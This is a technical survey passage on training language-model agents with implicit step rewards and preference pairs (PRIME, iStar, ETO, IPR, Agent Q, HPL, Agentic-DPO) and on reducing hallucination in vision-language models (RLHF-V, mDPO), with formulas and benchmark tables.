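When reinforcement learning uses only the final result, every token in a failed answer gets the same blame. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, add token scores from an implicit reward model that they train alongside the policy. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the scorer and a frozen reference. Each round then works as follows:

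1. The policy writes several answers to each problem (four in their main run), and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The scorer rates every token by its log-ratio to the reference.
4. The scorer trains on the same answers, raising the total score of correct ones and lowering that of incorrect ones.
5. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the final results.

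The labels in the first step apply to whole answers, but the scorer can raise an answer's total only by changing the probabilities of its tokens. A line of working that appears mostly in incorrect answers becomes less probable, while one that appears equally often in correct and incorrect answers changes little because the increases and decreases largely cancel. Over many answers, the scorer's log-ratios therefore come to differ from token to token.

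The policy's update weights the token at position $t$ by

$$A_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\big(r_\phi(y_s) - b_\phi\big) + \big(r_o(y) - b_o\big)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the scorer's rating of a token, $r_o$ is the result of the whole answer, and $b_\phi$ and $b_o$ are the corresponding averages over the other answers to the same problem. The first part gives each token credit for its own score and the scores that follow it. The second part is the same for every token. Used alone, it is the existing algorithm RLOO.

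Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming. It averaged 28.8 per cent on seven tests after supervised fine-tuning. After 240 training steps, RLOO had raised this to 36.9 per cent and PRIME to 41.0. PRIME needed only 40 per cent as many steps as RLOO to reach the same training reward, and with 592 steps its average rose to 43.9. The token scores thus account for about 4 points of the improvement, and the rest comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and, in the 592-step run, longer training.

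*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that adding up future scores also adds up the scorer's errors, and that the policy can learn to produce steps with undeservedly high ratings. PURE, a rival method, passes on only the lowest score in an answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that avoid step labels, including FreePRM, which infers them from whether the final answer was correct.

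### iStar and agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents that act over many turns. Their method, iStar, changes three things. The scorer trains on pairs of attempts with the trajectory-level DPO loss, so a task needs only a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. It rates a whole step at a time, including the agent's reasoning, because ratings of single tokens become too noisy in long attempts. And the reference is the previous version of the policy instead of the original model:

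$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A positive score therefore means that the scorer, using information about which recent attempts succeeded, assigns the action a higher probability than the agent did when choosing it.

The method standardises the final results within a group of attempts at the same task, separately standardises all the step scores in that group, and adds the two, with a weight $\alpha$ on the step scores. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and half the attempts fail, so each failed attempt has a standardised result of −1. In a failed attempt, a sensible step with a standardised score of +1 gets a total of −0.5, while a bad step with a score of −2 gets −2, so the agent learns to avoid the bad step four times as strongly.

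The table shows success rates in per cent over three training runs of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In the VisualSokoban puzzle, the agent sees a six-by-six grid and must push boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GiGPO also assigns credit to steps, by comparing actions taken from identical states in different attempts.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
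| No training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The step scores clearly improve on RLOO in both environments. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison is also an outside test of PRIME. It beat RLOO on WebShop by about 4 points, but its results fluctuated sharply later in training.

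Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14 and 48 per cent in reaching the speaker's goal in SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated conversations, but these figures are wrong. On hard scenarios, the score on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, increases of about 2 and 7 per cent. Conversation partners respond unpredictably, so the scorer may give the agent a higher score for luck.

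Further tests, with one training run each, compared variants of the method. On WebShop, RLOO alone reached 76.6 per cent. Token scores raised this to 82.0 and step scores to 89.1, but adding the step scores to the final result before standardising gave only 81.3. In VisualSokoban, using the game's own penalties for each step gave 87.5 per cent, compared with 93.0 for iStar.

### Whether fresh training data explains the gains

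A scorer with 65 per cent accuracy on chat answers can still be useful for training agents. This may be because PRIME and iStar keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs, so it rarely has to score unfamiliar text. Retraining can also correct the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer overrates a phrase and the policy starts to overuse that phrase, the next round contains failed attempts with the phrase, and retraining lowers its score.

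Cui and colleagues report that updating the scorer during training is key to PRIME's success, and that initializing it as a copy of the fine-tuned model worked better than initializing it from a trained process reward model. The benefit of the fixed scorer in the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues soon faded, with a gain of only 0.1 points in the second round.

But fresh data can't be the whole explanation, because Yuan and colleagues never retrained their scorer. They trained it on solutions from one 8-billion-parameter model, and it still improved the results of a Mistral model and a Llama model almost nine times as large. However, all three models were solving the same kind of mathematics problem, and none was learning to exploit the scorer.

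Retraining also can't raise accuracy above what the scorer achieves on familiar material. In tests by Razin and colleagues, that was 97 per cent for mathematics and 65 per cent for chat. PRIME and iStar made their largest gains on tasks where a program can check the result, and iStar's gains in conversation were small. Both methods still use the final result when updating the policy, which limits the damage from a wrong step score. Under these conditions, a scorer that is right only somewhat more often than chance can still help, because its random errors partly cancel over thousands of attempts.

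The direct test for agents would be to compare iStar using a scorer that keeps learning with iStar using a scorer frozen after the first rounds. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the scored unit and how the rewards combine, but did not try a frozen scorer.

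## Training text agents on better and worse behaviour

Training an agent with DPO requires deciding how much behaviour each pair should compare and what should determine which half is better. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a failed ALFWorld attempt that illustrates these choices. The agent must put a cool mug in a cabinet. It searches the kitchen, finds a mug in cabinet 4 and puts it in cabinet 1 without cooling it. It then treats the task as complete and issues commands such as "prepare for next task", which return "Nothing happens", until it runs out of steps. Another agent finds the same mug, cools it with the fridge, puts it in cabinet 1 and succeeds.

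Treat the successful attempt as the expert's, and suppose that the first agent makes the same mistake when it takes over from the expert with the mug in hand. There are then four ways to cut a pair out of the two attempts:

| What the pair compares | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | search, take mug, go to fridge, cool mug, go to cabinet, put mug in cabinet | a different search, take mug, go to cabinet, put mug in cabinet, useless commands |
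| The rest of the attempt | go to fridge, cool mug, go to cabinet, put mug in cabinet | go to cabinet, put mug in cabinet, useless commands |
| A group of actions | go to fridge, cool mug | go to cabinet, put mug in cabinet |
| A single action | go to fridge | go to cabinet |

Comparing whole attempts also makes the failed agent's search less likely, although the search was fine. Researchers use *step-level* both for pairs that compare the rest of an attempt and for pairs that compare a single action. A rest-of-attempt pair lowers the probability of the mistaken turn towards the cabinet and of every useless command after it, while a single-action pair affects only the turn.

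### Whole attempts

Song and colleagues' method, ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization), compares whole attempts at a task. It first trains a model to imitate the expert. The model then tries each training task once, and each attempt is paired with the expert's and ranked by final reward. The preferred attempt is usually the expert's original recording. DPO trains the model on these pairs, using the model from the start of the round as the reference policy. The new model tries the tasks again, and the cycle repeats. Like DAgger, ETO learns from the agent's own failures, but it doesn't collect new expert actions for the states where the agent went wrong.

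These are the average rewards, out of 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
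| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the rise from 67.2 to 72.4 means the agent completed seven more tasks out of 134. The largest gain was 12 points on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where, for example, an agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead. Adding the model's own successes to the supervised data helped much less, so most of the useful information seems to have come from the failures. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also improved, by 3 to 11 points. Scores for the same method vary between papers, though. ETO scored 68.5 on seen ScienceWorld tasks in the DMPO experiments, compared with 73.8 in these experiments.

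Song and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results on ALFWorld to its instability, made worse by a reward that is either 0 or 1. The results probably reflect the difficulty of running PPO on these models in 2024 more than a weakness of online training. In the later iStar experiments, the online algorithm RLOO more than tripled a Qwen model's success rate on WebShop.

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, ETO improved the agent for two rounds, but scores began to fall in the third. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than the supervised model it had started from. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert attempts. Likelihood displacement may also contribute, because the preferred attempts are ones the model has already learned to copy.

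ETO also needs expert demonstrations at the start. When Song and colleagues skipped the cloning and trained an untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of its own WebShop attempts, its reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Comparing two poor attempts doesn't show the model what a good one looks like. Fine-tuning the model on its own best attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and applying ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

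Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. The model followed the expert's attempt up to some step, then chose the next action itself. They labelled that action good or bad according to the final reward. With the original settings, the reward on WebShop fell to 8.3, less than half the untrained model's score. Lowering the learning rate tenfold and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the reward up to 62.8, which was still no better than supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the labels were at fault, because a sensible action can be labelled bad when a later mistake lowers the final reward.

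### Finishing the task several times from the same step

A better label for an action is the average result of several continuations, because one later blunder then counts for less. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, built a method called IPR on this idea. A frozen copy of the supervised model, the *scorer*, takes over after an action and finishes the task five times. The action's score is the average final reward of these *rollouts*:

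$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i$$

This is an estimate of how much reward the scorer can expect from that point on.

IPR has the agent being trained take over at each step of an expert attempt and continue to the end. It pairs the expert's actions from that step onwards with the agent's. It keeps the pair only if the agent's first action scores lower than the expert's by more than a threshold and the agent's final reward is also lower. The training loss is the sum of a DPO term on whole attempts, a DPO term on these partial-attempt pairs, and a supervised term on the expert's attempts.

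The threshold for ALFWorld is 0.5. Suppose the scorer succeeds in four of five rollouts after "go to fridge" and in two of five after "go to cabinet", since a competent agent can still turn round and cool the mug. The gap is 0.4, so IPR drops the pair. If only one of the "go to cabinet" rollouts succeeded, the gap would be 0.6 and IPR would keep the pair. Scores from only five rollouts are noisy. If the scorer's true success rate from some point is 50 per cent, its score will be 0.2 or below, or 0.8 or above, in 37.5 per cent of cases.

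The results below are average rewards for Llama-2-7B. In InterCodeSQL, the agent queries a database to answer a question, and its reward depends on how much the rows it returns overlap with the correct ones.

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO, best round | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR, first round | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
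| IPR, best round | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without whole-attempt pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without rest-of-attempt pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without the supervised term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The supervised term contributed most, followed by the rest-of-attempt pairs and then the whole-attempt pairs. Without the supervised term, the agent did worse than the supervised model on two of the three tasks. Xiong, Song and colleagues added the term to keep the agent likely to take the expert's actions, since an agent usually has far fewer right actions than wrong ones.

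The lead over ETO is somewhat less convincing because the reported scores are the highest test scores from any round, which inflates the results of both methods. The best round was the fourth on WebShop and the third on ALFWorld, and a fifth round lowered the score in every environment.

The researchers also checked the rollout scores against a hand-written rule that grades each WebShop page by its distance from the right product. The two matched on which action was better in up to 82 per cent of pairs. But the check included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.35, whereas the training threshold on WebShop was 0.01. The training data include many pairs with closer scores, so their labels are probably less accurate.

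### Searching a website for pairs

Rollouts from a single recorded attempt explore only a small part of the environment. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) explores more of it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each web page the agent reaches is a point in the tree, where the model proposes several possible actions. A frozen copy of the base model acts as a critic and ranks these actions by repeatedly picking the most useful one left. The search favours actions that have led to success so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and the model then continues until the attempt ends. The result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, is added to the running average of every action along the path.

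Two actions on the same page become a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. The value mixes the search result $\tilde Q$ with a score $\hat Q$ based on the critic's ranking:

$$Q(h, a) = \alpha\, \tilde Q(h, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat Q(h, a)$$

where $h$ is the agent's history. These are true single-action pairs, so luck later in the attempt affects them only through the averages. Putta and colleagues show that DPO on such pairs yields the optimal policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the actions' optimal values as rewards. In practice the values come from a limited search with an imperfect model, and the higher value wins every time, so the method only approximates this ideal.

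On WebShop, the starting model, a version of Mixtral trained for agent tasks, bought exactly the right product 28.6 per cent of the time. DPO on whole attempts raised this to 40.6 per cent (a chart caption in the paper gives 37.5), and adding the single-action pairs from tree search raised it by only another 0.9 points. Searching at test time helped far more, taking the starting model to 48.4 per cent and the DPO-trained model to 50.5. That is about level with the average person, at 50.0, but still below expert shoppers. The DPO agent fell short partly because it almost always chose from the first page of search results without looking at the next.

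The second test used OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, where a task takes 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as on WebShop. No program could check the result, so GPT-4V, a model that reads images, used the final screenshot and the list of actions to check the date and time, party size, customer's details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation.

| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on OpenTable | Success (%) |
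|---|---|
| No training | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 600 of its own successes | 67.2 |
| then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8 |
| then DPO on single actions, search results only | 75.2 |
| then DPO on single actions, with the critic's ranking | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned on successes, with search at test time | 84.3 |
| Full Agent Q, with search at test time | 95.4 |

The success rate rose from 18.6 to 81.7 per cent after a day of data collection. Nearly 49 of those 63 points came from fine-tuning on successful attempts, before any preference training. Still, single-action pairs beat whole-attempt pairs by 10 points here, and 6.5 of those came from the critic. GPT-4V supplied the training labels as well as judging the results, so the agent may have learned some habits that GPT-4V marks as successful but that would not satisfy a customer.

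### Groups of actions

Gao and colleagues argue that whole-attempt pairs and step-level labels both waste information. A pair of whole attempts gives a stable signal but doesn't show which part of a long attempt decided the outcome. Step-level labels from a handful of rollouts are noisy, and they can miss the value of an action that is useful only in combination with others, such as opening a fridge to fetch an apple. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), adds pairs of action groups to the whole-attempt and rest-of-attempt pairs used by ETO and IPR.

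They tried four ways of dividing an expert's attempt into groups:

- three groups of equal length;
- groups of three actions each;
- a new group wherever the model is unusually uncertain about its next action (the most uncertain fifth of steps);
- GPT-4o reads the attempt and marks where each sub-task begins.

For each group of expert actions, a frozen copy of the supervised model starts from the same history and generates another group of the same length. Five rollouts from the end of each group determine its score. In an example with three rollouts, the agent must put a clean apple in the fridge, and the group is "go to sinkbasin 1, clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1". Two rollouts succeed and the third fails because the agent tries to put the apple into a closed fridge, so the group scores 0.67.

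Each group gets five rollouts, so its score is as noisy as a single step's in IPR. Grouping may still help because there are fewer groups than steps to score. Cooling the mug also usually changes the chance of success more than walking to the fridge does, so the difference between two groups is easier to distinguish from the noise.

Gao and colleagues also give a proof that groups reduce the variance of the loss while adding only a small bias, but it is hard to apply to their experiments. The proof treats groups from the same attempt as independent, although each begins where the previous one ended, and its guarantee holds only for sufficiently long groups. With their own $\beta$ of 0.3, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted bias of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 39 actions, but an ALFWorld attempt in these tests can have at most 30.

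HPL introduces the group pairs in order of difficulty, using a *curriculum* that sorts them into a three-by-three grid by group length and by the gap between the two scores. For ALFWorld, the dividing lines are 3 and 6 actions for length, and 0.7 and 0.4 for the gap. Training begins with short groups that have a wide gap, then adds short groups with a medium gap and medium-length groups with a wide gap. The last phase uses all the pairs. The mug pair would probably be among the first, since it has only two actions on each side and one side leaves out the main step of the task.

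Results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs, are below. WebShop and InterCodeSQL show average reward.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.6 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 3.1 | 60.6 ± 1.1 | 66.7 ± 1.1 |
| ETO | 72.6 ± 2.5 | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 61.9 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 0.9 |
| IPR | 73.1 ± 1.8 | 78.1 ± 3.8 | 62.0 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 1.0 |
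| HPL, groups of three actions | 85.7 ± 2.6 | 78.6 ± 1.6 | 62.0 ± 1.0 | 69.4 ± 1.0 |
| HPL, groups by uncertainty | 83.1 ± 1.8 | 83.3 ± 1.9 | 62.8 ± 0.9 | 69.2 ± 0.5 |
| HPL, groups marked by GPT-4o | 82.6 ± 2.3 | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 63.0 ± 0.5 | 70.4 ± 1.3 |

HPL has a clear advantage in ALFWorld and a small one elsewhere. This fits the Agent Q results, where finer pairs made little difference on WebShop and a larger one on the longer OpenTable tasks. The environments differ in more than length, but one would expect this pattern if the main benefit of finer pairs is that they help locate the mistake in a long attempt.

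IPR's lead over ETO nearly disappears in this comparison, where both methods collected data for only one round. In IPR's own experiments, most of the WebShop improvement came in the third and fourth rounds. Repeated collection may therefore explain more of IPR's original results than the choice of pair does.

The way actions are grouped also affects performance. Arbitrary groups, such as every three actions, can split a sub-task. With these three-action groups, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 66.4 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, the same as with ETO, compared with 74.1 when GPT-4o marked the groups.

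Gao and colleagues also tested the parts of the method with the 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over all the measures, the full method scored 67.8, compared with 66.9 when sorting only by gap, 66.7 when sorting only by length, and 65.3 when mixing all the group pairs from the start. Even without the curriculum, HPL scored about 1.5 points higher than IPR. When they removed one kind of pair at a time, removing the group pairs lowered performance the most in every environment.

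### One likely mistake at each expert step

*Agentic-DPO* (July 2026) uses no rollouts. At each step of an expert's attempt, it samples four possible next actions from the model being trained. It discards any that it can't parse or that amount to the same decision as the expert's, then uses the most probable remaining action as the rejected one. If none remain, it skips the step. Suppose the expert, holding the mug, chooses "go to fridge 1", and the model proposes that action twice, "go to cabinet 1" once and something garbled once. The training pair is then "go to fridge 1" over "go to cabinet 1", and the simulator doesn't have to run either action.

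The model repeats the sampling in several rounds, so that the rejected actions keep up with its current mistakes. Extra candidates add little, and the benefit levels off at between two and four. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}\, \Delta \right) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

where $a^+$ is the expert's action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, $|a|$ is an action's length in tokens and $\Delta$ is the difference between their two log-ratios. Dividing by the square root of the length keeps long actions from dominating. The second term is the *supervised anchor*, which serves the same purpose as the supervised term in IPR.

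With $\beta = 0.008$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the anchor term contributes most of the gradient early in training. If the rejected action were a random sample from the reference policy, the gradients of the two terms would on average point in the same direction at the start of training, scaled by $\beta/2 = 0.004$ for the preference term and 0.5 for the anchor, so the preference term would be 125 times weaker. The preference term has more relative influence at steps where the model is already nearly certain of the expert's action, because the anchor's gradient is close to zero there.

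The two short actions in a pair may differ in format as well as content. If the expert's action is in a tidier format, DPO may teach the model the format instead of the decision. The method therefore rewrites both actions in the same randomly chosen style. A lookup tool may be named *find_user_id_by_name_zip* in one example and *lookup_customer_by_name_zip* in another, with its description changed to match, and the call may be written in either of two notations. Other examples insert a wrong action and its failure into the history just before the expert's step, which gives the model some practice at recovering from mistakes.

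Three benchmarks test the result. In StableToolBench the agent must call software tools, in τ-bench retail it serves a simulated customer over many turns, and in Mind2Web it predicts the next action in recorded web sessions. The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B over three runs. The last column gives training time per step on τ-bench, relative to supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web | Time per step |
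|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.5 | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 45.6 | 1 |
| Supervised, varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 52.4 | – |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 56.8 | – |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | – | 13.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

On StableToolBench, varied formats account for most of the improvement, and supervised fine-tuning can use them too. They barely help on τ-bench, so the increase from 23.8 to 41.4 there is better evidence that the preference pairs help. The evidence is not conclusive because Agentic-DPO's extra rounds also add supervised training through the anchor. A test that kept those rounds and removed only the preference term would separate the two effects. DFT, a reweighted form of supervised fine-tuning, reached 33.0 on τ-bench without any pairs, which is more than half of the gain from 21.7 to 41.4.

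Agentic-DPO's lead over GRPO at this size is well within the variation between runs. With the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, it was about 3 points ahead, so it at least seems to keep up. GRPO takes so much more compute per step because each step needs complete new conversations with the simulated customer. GRPO also had only four attempts per group, and on StableToolBench these were often all right or all wrong, which left it nothing to learn from. Larger groups would reduce that problem but take even more compute.

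ETO's low average of 20.9 with the largest model deserves limited weight because its results there were unstable, with a spread of 11.8 points between runs. With the smaller models, ETO scored 28.5 and 32.6, both well above supervised fine-tuning.

Removing parts of the method on StableToolBench showed how much it depends on supervised training. Without the supervised warm-up, accuracy fell to zero for both models tested, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B, because their output drifted too far from the required format to be parsed. With the warm-up but without the anchor, the Qwen model scored 72.5 per cent, below the 83.4 per cent it reached from supervised training on varied formats alone, so the preference term lowered accuracy when used without the anchor. The full method scored 90.9 per cent.

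The varied formats helped most when the test changed. When the researchers renamed tools, added irrelevant ones or padded the instructions, the full method dropped from 90.9 to 85.5 per cent, while a version without varied formats dropped from 88.0 to 76.6 per cent. Most of these changes had no counterpart in training, which suggests that the model had learned something about the decisions themselves.

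Agentic-DPO assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse, a weakness that the other methods in this section partly avoid. When an agent is looking for a mug, the shelf and the countertop may be equally good places to start, but if the expert tried the shelf, trying the countertop becomes the rejected action. IPR would usually drop such a pair because the rollout scores would be close. Agentic-DPO also trains only at states the expert reached, apart from the inserted mistakes, so it does little about compounding errors.

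### Preferring shorter attempts

Two attempts can both succeed and still differ in how long they take. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, train agents to use fewer steps and fewer tokens per step. They build on KTO, a relative of DPO that needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable for each attempt. Successful attempts of fewer than seven steps count as desirable, after GPT-4.1 mini has shortened their reasoning. Attempts with a middling reward or more than seven steps count as undesirable. To the implicit reward of each desirable attempt $\tau$ they add a bonus:

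$$b(\tau) = \frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per step}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

The bonus doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it can change the strength of an update but not its direction. At the start of training it slightly weakens the push from a short attempt, because the logistic curve in the loss is steepest at zero and the bonus moves the attempt away from there. The labels encourage brevity more directly. Even so, in tests on WebShop and on BabyAI, a simple grid world, Chen and colleagues report up to 26.9 per cent fewer steps than with plain KTO and up to 60.9 per cent fewer tokens than with behavioural cloning. Performance was up to 29.3 per cent higher than with cloning.

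### What takes the reward model's place

In their main forms, none of these methods trains a reward model, but each needs another way to judge the agent's attempts. ETO uses the environment's final score. IPR and HPL use that score to judge parts of an attempt, which takes many more model calls. For ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues count about 30,000 calls to collect ETO's pairs and 750,000 for IPR's. HPL needs about 200,000 more for its groups, in addition to the calls for the pairs it shares with the other two. Training on the pairs takes less than half an hour for each method, while IPR's rollouts take over six hours.

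To avoid the computation that rollouts require, Xiong, Song and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on 70,000 actions with rollout scores, then used it to score new actions. On WebShop, Llama-2-7B reached 68.9 with this model's scores, compared with 71.3 using rollouts and 67.4 for ETO, which uses neither. The reward model also raised Llama-3-8B's score from 66.2 to 70.6, compared with 72.0 using rollouts, although it had seen none of Llama-3-8B's actions in training. It thus kept most of the benefit of rollouts for Llama-3-8B, but only about two fifths of it for Llama-2-7B.

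The choice of pair also depends on what is available to judge the actions. Rollouts require an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated kitchen and often impossible on a live website. Putta and colleagues warn that a searching agent may make irreversible mistakes with emails or payments. Where resetting is easy and attempts are long, comparing groups of actions has given the best results so far. ETO needs only one full attempt per task and a final score, which makes it a reasonable choice for short tasks such as those in WebShop. If a system is too risky to experiment on and only expert recordings exist, the only available pairs compare single actions with the expert's, and the recordings need to cover the situations that matter.

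## Models that read images and video

A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input. In the usual design, described in *HII-DPO* (2026), a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector maps them into the same space as word vectors, and a language model writes an answer from the image and the question. These models often describe things that aren't in the image, an error called *hallucination*. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers from GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9 per cent of them.

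DPO looks well suited to the problem because a faithful answer and a hallucinated one make a natural preference pair. The input is now the image $m$ together with the question $q$, so the implicit reward of an answer $y$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)}$. Both answers have the same input, so the partition function still cancels and the loss keeps its form. However, the loss does not require the model to use the image.

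### Learning the preference without the image

Take a photo of a kitchen table with a plate and a cup on it. The preferred caption is "a plate and a cup", and the rejected one is "a plate and a knife". There is no knife, but knives often lie next to plates, so a model that relies on its language habits will tend to mention one. The captions differ only in their last word. In this invented example, the reference policy ignores the photo, and two trained policies have learned from the pair in different ways:

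| Probability of the last word | Reference policy | Policy that uses the image | Policy that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cup", given the photo | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "knife", given the photo | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "cup", given a crop without the cup | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, training lowers the DPO loss of both policies from 0.693 to 0.595. One policy has learned to check the table for a cup, while the other has learned to say "cup" more often and "knife" less often, even when the photo shows a knife.

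Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether this happens in practice by using ordinary DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs with and without the images. On MMHalBench, a set of questions about photos with GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. The method evidently got no measurable benefit from the images, though this doesn't prove that the two models learned the same thing. Collecting more pairs didn't improve its results either.

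In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a model that had not yet had preference training. They measured how much higher a likelihood the model assigned to an accurate answer than to a hallucinated one, once with the image and once with only the question. The differences were distributed in the same shape in both cases, which suggests that the model's preference depended largely on the text.

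Yu and colleagues found that models invented objects more often in familiar scenes. They measured how often models invented any of ten objects common in living rooms. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, the rate was 25.2 per cent across all images and 41.8 per cent in images of living rooms. GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2 to 19.4 per cent.

### Correcting only the wrong words

RLHF-V tries to make the preference pairs more informative. When two long descriptions each contain different mistakes, people often can't agree on which is better, and the label doesn't show which words were wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of a model's answer. They used the corrected version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, so the two differed in little except the facts. They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged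 64 words and between two and three corrected segments, and 41 per cent of the corrections concerned objects.

Their loss also gives the corrected words more weight. In place of the ordinary log-probability of an answer, it uses

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[ \sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \right]$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $\gamma = 5$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. If 6 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 10 to 36 per cent.

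The starting model was Muffin, which has 13 billion parameters. On Object HalBench, which compares detailed descriptions with a list of the objects in each photo, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5 to 12.2 per cent. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8 per cent reduction, comes from a separate test of 146 answers checked by people, in which the rate of object hallucinations fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent.

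The share of those 146 answers containing any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. Half of that drop came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an ordinary set of human-labelled questions about images, which alone brought the rate to 65.1. Plain DPO on the corrections lowered it to 57.5. Giving corrected words extra weight accounts for the last 2 points, or three answers, and made errors about numbers slightly more common. The corrections seem to have mattered much more than the extra weighting.

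### Holding the answer fixed and damaging the image

Better answer pairs still leave the model free to learn that "cup" beats "knife" in general. Wang and colleagues added pairs in which only the image differs. Their method, mDPO, keeps the preferred answer $y_w$ and compares its implicit reward under the original image $m_w$ with its reward under a damaged image $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)} \right)$$

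This loss separates the two policies in the kitchen example. For the policy that uses the image, "cup" became twice as likely with the photo and half as likely with the crop, so the loss is 0.626. For the policy that ignores the image, the two terms are equal and the loss stays at 0.693.

In mDPO, the damaged image is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original. Yu and colleagues had stopped using random crops to vary the training images, because a crop can remove an object that the caption mentions, which teaches the model to hallucinate. mDPO uses the same mismatch by labelling the cropped image as the worse match.

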